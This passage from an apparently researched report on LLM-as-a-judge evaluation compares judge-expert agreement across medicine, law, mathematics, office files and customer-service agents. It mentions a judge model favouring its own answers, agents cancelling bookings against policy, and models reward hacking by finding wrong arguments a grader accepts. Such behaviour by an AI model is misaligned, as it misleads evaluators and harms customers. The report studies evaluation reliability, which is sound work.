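The judge seems to have lost much of its ability to catch errors, although neither the judge nor the experts have changed. An evaluator can detect this by having a second expert grade the same outputs and calculating that expert's *q* against the first expert's verdicts. If the second expert independently makes the same kind of errors, their *q* for the stronger model is 0.59, hardly better than the judge's. Raw agreement between the two experts shows the problem much less clearly, since it falls only from 96% to 93%.

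### Evidence that experts get it wrong

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took the tasks on which experts had preferred a human professional's work to GPT-5's and asked other experts in the same occupation how serious GPT-5's failure was. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about 26% were "bad". The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". But in 23% of the ratings, the second expert preferred GPT-5's work. A language-model judge with the same preference would have been counted as wrong when compared with the original verdict.

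The researchers re-examined only the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, so the 23% figure doesn't mean that it deserved to win that share of them. A second look at its wins would presumably have reversed some of those as well. The researchers note that ordinary disagreement between experts would produce roughly the same figure. It may be a little low, because the answer options revealed that the first expert had preferred the human's work.

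When a model and an expert disagree in physics, further calculation can settle who is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, each of which would typically take a leading expert up to a day. An automated check, rather than a judge, compared each model's numerical answer with the specialist's. The check initially marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems where the specialist's own solution contained a subtle error. These errors were found when the researchers consulted the specialists, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

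Wrong reference solutions lower the scores of the best models most, because these models lose credit for correct answers to hard problems that weaker models would probably have failed anyway. The corrections may also be incomplete, since people suspect a reference solution only when a good model's answer differs from it. Some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a specialist and a model could in principle have made the same mistake.

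Experts can also approve work that contains errors. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reports that physicists often have to work through a long solution themselves before they can spot a mistake in it. Few evaluations allow time for that. GDPval's tasks took professionals about 404 minutes, nearly four times as long as the experts spent on a first grading, so the graders usually can't have redone the work themselves.

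As models improve, experts may also find less to correct. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, physicians could improve on answers from the company's September 2024 models but not on those from its April 2025 models. The newer answers may have had few faults left, or the physicians may have made improvements that the scoring missed, because a language model scored the answers only against criteria that physicians had written.

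When outputs are close in quality, differences between experts can be larger than differences between systems. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated analyses of lung cancer data by AI agents with and without added instructions for the task. The two kinds of agent differed by only 0.39 points in overall quality, while the experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, so no judge could have agreed closely with both experts.

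### Building a better reference

Having several experts grade each output removes much of the random error. If three experts each wrongly reject 4% of good outputs, independently of one another, their majority vote will wrongly reject only about 0.5%. In the example above, this raises the perfect judge's *q* on the stronger model from 0.57 to 0.92. However, experts with the same training or the same unclear rubric will share some errors, and voting won't remove those.

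An evaluator who can't afford three experts for every output can use disagreement between model judges to decide where extra grades are most useful. In *CulturalRiddles*, two people disagreed about whether an answer was right in 27% of the cases where two model judges disagreed, but in about 3% of the cases where the judges agreed. The two judges also shared about two thirds of their errors, which can't be found by looking for disagreement, so a random sample is still necessary.

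Adjudicators of disputed outputs need enough time to redo the crucial parts of the work, and the tools a professional would use, such as software to run the code or repeat the calculation. They also need the right specialty. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed passages where they had disagreed with a judge. After reading the judge's reasoning, where there was any, they could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. They switched more often when the question was close to their field but outside it. The paper's explanation is that the reasoning cleared up details they didn't know. But experts outside their specialty may also be easier to persuade of something false, which is another reason for adjudicators to record their own verdicts first.

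A statistical model can separate how strict an expert is from how good the output is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It describes the odds that an output gets score *k* rather than the score just below it:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold.

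Each output has a quality, each criterion has a difficulty and each expert has a severity. The threshold accounts for how each expert uses the scale, since some avoid the highest and lowest scores.

When grades are pass/fail and difficulty and threshold are set to zero, an expert of severity 0 passes 73% of outputs of quality 1, and an expert of severity 1 passes 50%. If the stricter expert takes over between two rounds of grading, the experts' pass rate for such outputs falls by 23 points, and an unchanged judge will seem to have become 23 points more generous.

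Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings by 15 people of news summaries from 19 sources, most of them versions of language models. By average rating, the language model T5 wrote the best machine summaries that weren't simply copied from the article. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The raters who scored one of those two models were unusually severe.

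The researchers call this a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately for each source because they couldn't estimate a joint version, so scores from different fits may not be on the same scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies such models to judges too, fitting one model to the human raters and another to the judges.

Adjusting for differences between experts works across model generations only if the experts' work overlaps, for example because each new round includes some old outputs. If every expert misses the same error, the adjusted estimate of quality will still be too high.

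### The alternative annotator test

No expert agrees perfectly with the others, so it would be unfair to expect a judge to. To pass the alternative annotator test, a judge only has to do about as well as a typical expert. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend using at least three experts and find that 50 to 100 outputs are usually enough.

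1. Leave out one expert. For each output, calculate the share of the remaining experts who gave the same verdict as the judge, and the share who gave the same verdict as the left-out expert.
2. Calculate how often the judge's share is at least as high as the left-out expert's, and how often the expert's share is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the expert's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
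4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose three experts and a judge give pass/fail verdicts on 100 outputs. All three experts disagree with the judge on 15 of them. Expert A disagrees with the other two experts and the judge on 8 outputs, B on 5 and C on 1.

| Left-out expert | Judge closer to the other two | Expert closer to the other two | Ties | Judge's rate | Expert's rate | Result with ε = 0.2 |
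|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 15 | 77 | 0.85 | 0.92 | Judge wins |
| B | 5 | 15 | 80 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Judge wins |
| C | 1 | 15 | 84 | 0.85 | 0.99 | Not significant |

The judge wins against two of the three experts and passes, even though it contradicts a unanimous panel on 15% of the outputs. With an allowance of 0.15, it wouldn't win against any of them. An allowance of 0.2 may be reasonable for someone who needs a large dataset labeled cheaply, but it is far too large for ranking models that are a few points apart.

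Calderon and colleagues tried six models as judges on ten datasets, and on nine, at least one model passed with some kind of prompt. On the MT-Bench comparisons from 2023, none of the six passed with a basic prompt. That result is weak evidence against the judges because each comparison had only about two expert verdicts, which usually left a single expert to compare against.

A judge that barely distinguishes good outputs from bad ones can do well on the test if nearly all outputs deserve the same grade. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, experts gave the top mark in 89% of their ratings for consistency with the article. Mistral 7B gave the top mark about as often and passed the test on this criterion, although its scores over the whole dataset correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer grades. Evaluators of strong models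 will often need this correction, because most of the outputs they grade are good.

The adapted version in *AltRA-Test* measures whether agreement within a panel drops when the judge replaces a member. The researchers checked its results using photographs with established labels. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

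### Why matching human agreement is not enough

Many researchers consider a judge good enough once it agrees with experts as well as the experts agree with each other. A judge can meet this standard by making the same errors as the experts. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are bad, ten with obvious faults and ten with subtle ones, and the judge and all the experts catch only the obvious faults. Agreement is then perfect by every measure, but half of the bad outputs pass, and no test based only on expert verdicts can detect the missed faults.

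The rule is also easiest to meet where experts agree least. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders on tasks from 14 earlier studies, using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their agreement averaged 0.61, and all the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, human agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models agreed less with people on these tasks, but here all of them met the rule.

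In an extreme case, a judge can reach the human level of agreement with experts even though that level is only slightly above chance. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, a non-expert and a professional team labeled the same items with a kappa of 0.17. Five models had kappas of 0.17 to 0.26 with the professional team, so all five reached the human level. The paper rightly concludes that none of them is reliable. The two most advanced models had kappas of 0.21, no better than the 0.26 of the original judge, GPT-4.1.

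Requiring a minimum level of agreement among experts prevents the worst of these results. In simulations, *AltRA-Test* found that a judge giving random verdicts began to pass only when human agreement was below 0.1, and it recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. That minimum excludes a random judge, but an evaluator who wants to separate close models should set it much higher.

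A judge sometimes agrees with experts more than the experts agree with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, two judges had average kappas of 0.59 and 0.55 with individual experts, while the experts' average kappa with each other was 0.48. This pattern appears when a judge makes fewer random errors than a typical expert, but also when it has picked up a bias that most of the experts share. We can't tell from the agreement figures which explanation is right.

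Some judges seem to reach the human level only because researchers compare them with an average of several people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people scored answers to questions about culture. The judges appeared to exceed the human level when the researchers compared them with the average of the three people. When the researchers compared them with one person at a time, the average correlation was 0.418, lower than the 0.474 between two people. On two more subjective rubrics, the judges reached only 58% and 66% of the human level.

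To look for errors that the judge and the experts share, an evaluator needs some outputs whose quality is known without relying on anyone's verdict. One way to get them is to plant errors in some of a set of good outputs, then give the whole set to both the judge and the experts. If both miss the same errors, their agreement on ordinary outputs is only weak evidence that they are right. Planted errors may be easier to find than a strong model's own, so it is only mildly reassuring if the judge and the experts catch them.

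### When experts are the only standard

Experts are the best available reference for taste and professional judgment. A calculation can confirm the answer to a physics problem, but nothing outside the profession can settle whether a slide deck is well designed or a memo has the right tone. If nearly all experienced designers prefer one layout, a judge that scores another higher is wrong in the sense that matters to the people who use its scores.

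This is a good reason to rely on a panel's considered view, but a weaker reason to rely on one expert's quick verdict, which other experts may well reject, as the second review in GDPval shows.

Much professional work can also be judged objectively. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost to the human professional because they hadn't followed the instructions, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Other faults included missing files and wrong calculations. An evaluator can check many of these faults directly, record them separately, and rely on the experts' preferences only for what nobody can check.

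On questions of taste or values, the majority's view may not be the only legitimate one. *AltRA-Test* includes a dataset in which people of different ages, education levels, genders and races rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four judges passed the test against all the raters together, but only one of them also passed within each of the 13 demographic groups. Professions also have schools of thought, and an evaluator who knows of them can measure the judge's agreement with each one separately. If experts are still evenly split after a careful review, the evaluator should report the split, because there is no correct verdict for the judge to match.

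## Whether judges have kept pace in medicine, law, mathematics and other professional work

Since 2025, researchers have compared language-model judges with experts in medicine, law, finance, mathematics and office work, often on the newest models at the time. Agreement is close to the human level when the judge checks specific facts against an expert's list. It is much lower when the judge must decide on its own which of two good answers is better, or whether a legal argument holds. Few of these studies repeat an earlier measurement on newer models, so most of the evidence on whether judges have kept pace is indirect.

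### Medicine

In OpenAI's HealthBench, a judge decides whether a response meets each of the criteria that physicians approved. OpenAI checked the judge by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts, using a measure called macro-F1. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, this treats the physician's verdict as correct and averages two scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". Each score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

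For "met", TP counts the criteria that both the judge and the physician mark as met, FP those that only the judge marks as met, and FN those that only the physician marks as met. If physicians mark 77% of criteria as met and the judge marks every criterion as met, raw agreement is 77%. But F1 is 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so macro-F1 is only 0.44.

Physicians often disagree with each other about these criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed the validation data, in which 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, usually two per case. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36, given that 77.0% of their verdicts were "met". They disagreed most often, at 30.0%, on criteria about seeking missing context. A judge could match the physicians on this test and still agree only modestly with any one of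 them.

Another medical benchmark, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), sets its standard for the judge in advance. Three senior physicians assessed 159 answers. The judge is acceptable if its macro-F1 reaches the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. A smaller sample makes the second condition easier to meet because it widens the interval. All the answers came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check covers only one level of capability.

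*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with 620 questions from daily practice that US physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, in June 2026. OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 answered the questions. Then 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabeled answers to questions in their own specialty on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The three general-purpose models judged the same pairs.

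The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five criteria. The judges mostly agreed with the physicians about first place but not about the other places. Ranking four systems on five criteria involves 30 pairwise comparisons, so each published average of Kendall's tau can be converted to the number of pairs a judge ordered the same way as the physicians.

| Judge | Average tau with physicians | Pairs in the wrong order, of 30 |
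|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 18 |
| Panel of judges | −0.067 | 16 |

A random order would get 15 pairs wrong on average. A judge that puts OpenEvidence first on every criterion gets at least 15 right, so, ties aside, the panel must have misplaced it at least once. If Gemini always put OpenEvidence first, all eight of its errors were among the 15 pairs of general-purpose models, where it did no better than guessing.

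OpenEvidence was easy to pick as the winner. On accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7% of its comparisons, while the runner-up lost slightly more often than it won. In the TREC search competitions, where the leading systems were close together, judges and assessors disagreed about the top of the ranking.

Noise explains some of the disagreement lower in the ranking. Claude and Gemini were only 0.6 points apart on accuracy, and they swapped places when the researchers repeated the analysis with physicians instead of questions as the random sample. But only three of the 15 pairs of general-purpose models were less than 7 points apart. A clearer problem was that GPT-5.5, as a judge, favoured its own answers, which physicians liked least, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. The panel of judges didn't correct this bias, and it did worse than two of the three single judges.

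The physicians' verdicts are a weak reference too. Two physicians who compared the same pair came within one step of each other on a five-point scale 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 52% expected from random answers. Their weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on verifiability. The median comparison took about two minutes. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 it contacted finished. However, the authors have no affiliation with the company and planned their analysis in advance.

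The judges may also have been capable of better grading than they showed, since they ran with minimal reasoning and their prompt told them to call a tie only when they could not tell the answers apart. That instruction may be one reason their verdicts were more extreme than the physicians'.

Which system physicians rate best may depend on the questions and on the physicians themselves. Feng and colleagues discuss another 2026 study in which 12 physicians at one institution scored answers one at a time against rubrics and preferred the general-purpose models to specialised tools, including OpenEvidence.

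### Law and finance

*PRBench*, whose tasks come from law and finance, chose its judge, o4-mini, from three candidates. The table gives each candidate's average agreement with two experts and the experts' agreement with each other.

| Rater | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.813 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.801 | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.535 |

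The two best judges score slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1, so they are about level. Both are older than the models they graded, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest of the three candidate judges did worst. A judge can therefore reach the human level when grading models newer than itself.

The judge had a lot of help from experts, who decided in advance what a good response must contain. They wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task, and each criterion had to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and contain everything needed to apply it. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria. Macro-F1 was higher than in HealthBench for both judges and experts.

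Broader criteria produced a very different result in Poland. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the 2025 entrance exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on the same case. The exam committee and GPT-4o both graded the judgments. The researchers gave GPT-4o a correct legal analysis and criteria drawn from the committee's documents.

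| Graded model | Total, committee | Total, judge | Use of law (of 30), committee | Use of law (of 30), judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

With a pass mark of 50, the judge would have passed all three models, while the committee passed none. The committee's scores for GPT-4.1 and Bielik were 29 points apart, compared with 3 points for the judge's. On language and style, the two graders were within a point of each other for GPT-4.1 and Claude. Nearly all of the difference between the graders came from legal and factual reasoning. The judge gave Claude almost full marks for its use of the law, even though the committee found that it had cited articles that do not exist.

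The committee members had also found the texts convincing at first, and noticed the faults only on closer reading. In any study where experts grade quickly, they and the judge may agree on a first impression that a careful reader would reject.

Three texts about one case are too few to establish a typical error rate. GPT-4o was also older than the two stronger models it graded, and the committee probably knew that models had written the texts. Still, errors of 51 to 77 points on a 100-point scale are far too large to be noise. The results probably differ from PRBench's because the criteria differ. To decide whether a judgment uses "applicable" law, the grader has to do the legal analysis, even with a model solution at hand.

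### Mathematics

Inexpensive judges agree fairly well with experts about whether an olympiad proof is acceptable. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested several on two collections of proofs that experts had graded from 0 to 7. Kappa ranged from 0.604 to 0.717 on IMO-GradingBench and from 0.609 to 0.730 on ProofBench, which contains 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Experts passed 21.6% of the ProofBench proofs.

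The study also combined several judges into a panel, which passed a proof either when most members approved it or only when all did. Based on the published figures, the majority rule had a *p* of 0.82 and a *q* of about 0.94. Requiring unanimity raised *q* to about 0.98 but cut *p* to 0.59.

A unanimity rule is useful when most proofs are wrong because it accepts few of them, but it would work badly for a stronger prover. If these error rates stayed the same, a model with 90% correct proofs would score about 74% under the majority rule and 53% under unanimity. Evaluators who choose a rule to suit one year's weak provers can therefore badly underrate the next year's.

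The same study compared one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the experts separately for each graded model. The judge's pass rate was lower than the experts' by 2.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.9 for o3. The gap was smallest for the model from the judge's own family, but with 145 proofs per model the differences could be due to chance.

Results are less reassuring for harder proofs. On the university-level proofs of Gonzalez and colleagues, even the judge that came closest to the experts' pass rate approved many proofs that the experts had failed. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* found that its automatic grader tracked experts closely on average, but it still recommends human verification when an individual grade must be correct.

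Experts begin to disagree with each other when they grade research-level mathematics. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several mathematicians graded solutions to the same 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave the same grade in 56.2% of pairs and came within one point in 89.6%. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the logic was faulty, a question on which two graders flipping coins would agree 50% of the time.

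Some of these disagreements arose because the second grader didn't know of a theorem the model cited. The main graders wrote the questions, so they should make this mistake less often. But an evaluator who hires other mathematicians to check a judge on such work would record some of the judge's correct verdicts as errors.

### Office files and customer service

The highest agreement on current models comes from a benchmark of office work in *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026). Models produce files such as spreadsheets, slide decks and reports from blueprints, scans, maps and charts. The judge, GPT-6 Luna, opens the finished files, views the pages, runs code to inspect formulas and decides whether each criterion is met. The graded models include Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

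For 50 tasks, three experts graded one model's files without knowing which model had made them. The judge agreed with an expert on 96.2% of criteria, and two experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. Kappa was 0.91 for the judge and 0.996 among the experts. According to the paper, near-unanimity is unsurprising because the criteria concern computed values, tolerances, required fields and formatting rules. The judge doesn't receive the source documents, since each criterion already states what the file should contain.

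These figures are excellent, but the judge still differed from an expert about 19 times as often as two experts differed from each other. Measured against the majority of the experts, it wrongly passed 7.1% of unmet criteria and wrongly failed 2.1% of met ones, so *q* was 0.93 and *p* was 0.98. Its total error rate was 3.8%. At that rate, the worst-case bound of Dorner and colleagues guarantees the order of two models only if their scores are more than 7.6 points apart. The best and worst of the four models are 3.9 points apart on the overall score, so the judge's errors could have reversed even their order. This is unlikely, but ruling it out would require a separate error rate for each model, and 50 sets of files leave only about 12 per model.

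Judge errors also affect which criteria count as difficult. MKA reports a separate score on criteria that, according to the same judge, older models did not reliably pass. Some criteria are in that group only because the judge wrongly failed correct work. If the judge repeats those mistakes, no future model can reach 100%, and the limit will affect the best models first.

Agents that take actions on a user's behalf are harder to judge. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, in which an agent serves customers of an airline or a shop and can change their records. The judge read each conversation and marked it pass or fail. When it judged the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2% of episodes.

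Two people labeled 120 of the episodes. In 11 of these, the agent had changed a record against company policy, for instance by cancelling a booking that was not eligible for cancellation. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of them, depending on what it was given to read. A stronger judge passed six and caught the other five. With only 11 cases, the stronger judge's true rate of catching such violations could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

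When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 violations but also marked most of the correct episodes as failures. A simple rule with no language model also caught all 11 by checking whether the database had changed in tasks where it shouldn't. Using this rule requires knowing in advance whether a change is right, and companies rarely have that information for real customers.

In *ToolTurns* (2026), a study of agents, the judge agreed with humans more on the narrower question of whether the agent had completed the task (kappa of 0.68) than on five aspects of dialogue quality (weighted kappa of 0.53). Weighted kappa is usually higher than unweighted kappa, so the real difference may be larger.

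### Why results from different studies don't form a trend

The table puts the main results in order, from the most specific questions to the most open.

| Study | What the judge decides | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKA | Whether a file has a stated value or feature | Kappa 0.91 | Kappa 0.996 |
| *PRBench* | Whether a response meets an expert's criterion | Kappa 0.60 | Kappa 0.59 |
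| *ToolTurns* | Whether an agent completed its task | Kappa 0.68 | – |
| *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* | Whether a proof is acceptable | Kappa 0.60–0.73 | – |
| *ToolTurns* | How good a dialogue is | Weighted kappa 0.53 | – |
| Feng and colleagues | Which of two medical answers is better | Tau −0.20 to 0.47, on rankings | Weighted kappa 0.09–0.38 |
| Karp and colleagues | How good a legal judgment is | Scores 51 to 77 points too high | – |

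In professional work with written criteria, kappa between judges and experts rose from 0.60 in PRBench in 2025 to 0.91 in MKA in 2026. Agreement among the experts themselves rose from 0.59 to 0.996 between the same two studies. Human experts can't have improved that much in a year. MKA's criteria are easier to apply, so the higher kappa doesn't show that judges made rapid progress. PRBench's judges did better relative to the experts, since they matched expert agreement and MKA's judge fell short of it.

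The two studies differ in judge, graded models, tasks, rubrics, experts and sampling, so nobody can attribute the change in kappa to any one of these. The MKA check, for example, used only highly weighted criteria and left out some that the models had easily passed, to balance passes and fails. Kappa could be lower on an ordinary sample.

Published figures may also overstate how well judges have kept pace. Researchers who build a benchmark usually try several judges and prompts, keep one that agrees well with experts and publish its results. A later team does the same with a different judge. Each team can then report good agreement even if every judge agrees less with experts when grading later models.

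### The same judge on successive model generations

A direct test would keep the judge, tasks and grading rules the same and have experts grade a new sample from each generation of models. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, kept all three the same but did not have experts grade each generation. They wrote 615 questions from business-school cases and had one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade four successive OpenAI models against rubrics based on the instructors' solutions.

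| Graded model | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% |

The gains shrink with each release. Patel and colleagues attribute the small last gain to scores nearing the maximum, which is plausible, but a judge that could no longer tell good answers from very good ones would produce the same curve. This limitation could also explain why Claude Fable 5, a much larger model, scored 88.0%, against 88.4% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Patel and colleagues suggest that Fable 5's developers concentrated on software engineering.

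The human check is too small to decide between these explanations. Three people who had experience grading business students wrote their own rubrics and graded answers before seeing the automatic rubrics and grades. The published statistics are based on ten answers that all three graded. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the human scores, and for ten independent answers the 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.9. In 74% of cases the graders preferred the judge's score to their own or thought it equally good, but they had already seen the judge's score by then. Ten answers are far too few to compare agreement on GPT-4 Turbo with agreement on GPT-5.4.

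Patel and colleagues also had two other small judges grade three of the models, and all three judges ranked those models in the same order. The ranking is therefore less likely to be the result of one judge's quirks. But the judges may share mistakes, so their agreement is only weak evidence of how experts would rank the models.

In mathematics, *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) collected expert grades for two generations of Gemini. Its system for solving olympiad problems ran once with Gemini 2.5 Pro and once with Gemini 3 Pro. Mathematicians, medallists and writers of competition problems graded both full runs blind, and their scores were highly consistent with the automatic grader's. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one run per model.

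The paper also advises researchers to treat any divergence between the grader and the experts as a possible sign of reward hacking, in which a model finds incorrect arguments that the grader accepts. If stronger models do this more often, agreement would fall first on the newest generation.

Zhang and Coston's second validation of their judge adds one more comparison across model generations. The judge's labels for computer code stayed reliable, but agreement on what a response claims to estimate fell.

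Machine translation has the best existing template for a longer series. Each year, the organisers of the WMT competition collect new systems and human ratings and test automatic metrics against those ratings, as in the 2019 results on top-ranked systems. Other fields could copy this, but a yearly correlation is hard to interpret if the languages, the rating method and the metrics under test also change. The highest correlation may rise because someone entered a better metric, even while the correlation for every older metric falls.

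An unchanged metric such as BLEU makes it easier to compare results from different years. If agreement with people falls for both BLEU and an unchanged judge, the new systems may be closer in quality or the ratings may be noisier. If it falls only for the judge, the judge is probably less suited to the new systems than to the old ones. In professional work, an evaluator could keep using one old judge alongside the current best one to make years easier to compare.

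### Whether newer judges are better judges

Replacing the judge regularly could solve the problem if judges improve as fast as the models they grade. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in the spring of 2026. Among OpenAI's main models, kappa rose with each release on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, but barely changed on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences.

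| Judge | Released | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.309 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.606 | 0.457 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result on JudgeBench, 0.875, but reached only 0.489 on MT-Bench. The preference labels probably limit scores on MT-Bench, because people often disagreed about the same answers and even a perfect judge of quality would disagree with many of the labels.

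Raw agreement makes the judges' weak results on preferences look stronger. On MT-Bench, raw agreement excluding ties was 33.8 to 41.3 points above kappa for every judge. The average gap was 23.7 points on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers. When two options are equally likely, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80, so a gap of about 10 points is normal after correcting for chance.

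The answers in these benchmarks stay the same from year to year, so the improvement on JudgeBench shows that newer judges are better at grading a fixed set of answers, but not that they have improved as fast as the models they now have to grade.

### Two readings of the record

Judges may improve along with the graded models, in which case agreement holds as long as evaluators keep replacing the judge. The JudgeBench results support this, and so does tau2-bench, where the stronger judge caught five of the 11 violations and the weaker one caught at most one. MKA's judge, which was released in the same period as the models it graded, also did well.

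The study of clinical questions does not fit this reading easily. Its judges were leading models of mid-2026, grading answers from models of the same generation, and the best of them still misordered eight of 30 pairs. Newer judges also did no better on MT-Bench, and the newest candidate judge in PRBench was the worst. The physicians' low agreement with each other explains part of the clinical result, but not a judge's preference for its own answers.

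The other reading is that agreement holds only where the criteria are factual and narrow. This fits more of the evidence, including the contrast within *ToolTurns*, where the same judge graded both kinds of question. Similarly, mathematicians agree with one another far more often about a final result than about the logic behind it.

Tau2-bench shows that a narrow criterion isn't enough for judges to do well. The judges did badly at deciding whether a policy allows a cancellation, which is a factual question with a yes-or-no answer. In MKA and PRBench, by contrast, an expert had written down what to look for in each task. The evidence therefore supports the more limited claim that judges have kept up where experts have already worked out the answer and the judge only has to find it in the output.

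On this view, high agreement is largely due to the people who write the criteria. An expert spent three to eight hours on each MKA task, including the rubric. When new models produce good work that the criteria don't anticipate, a better judge may recognise it, but can give credit for it only if the grading rules allow.
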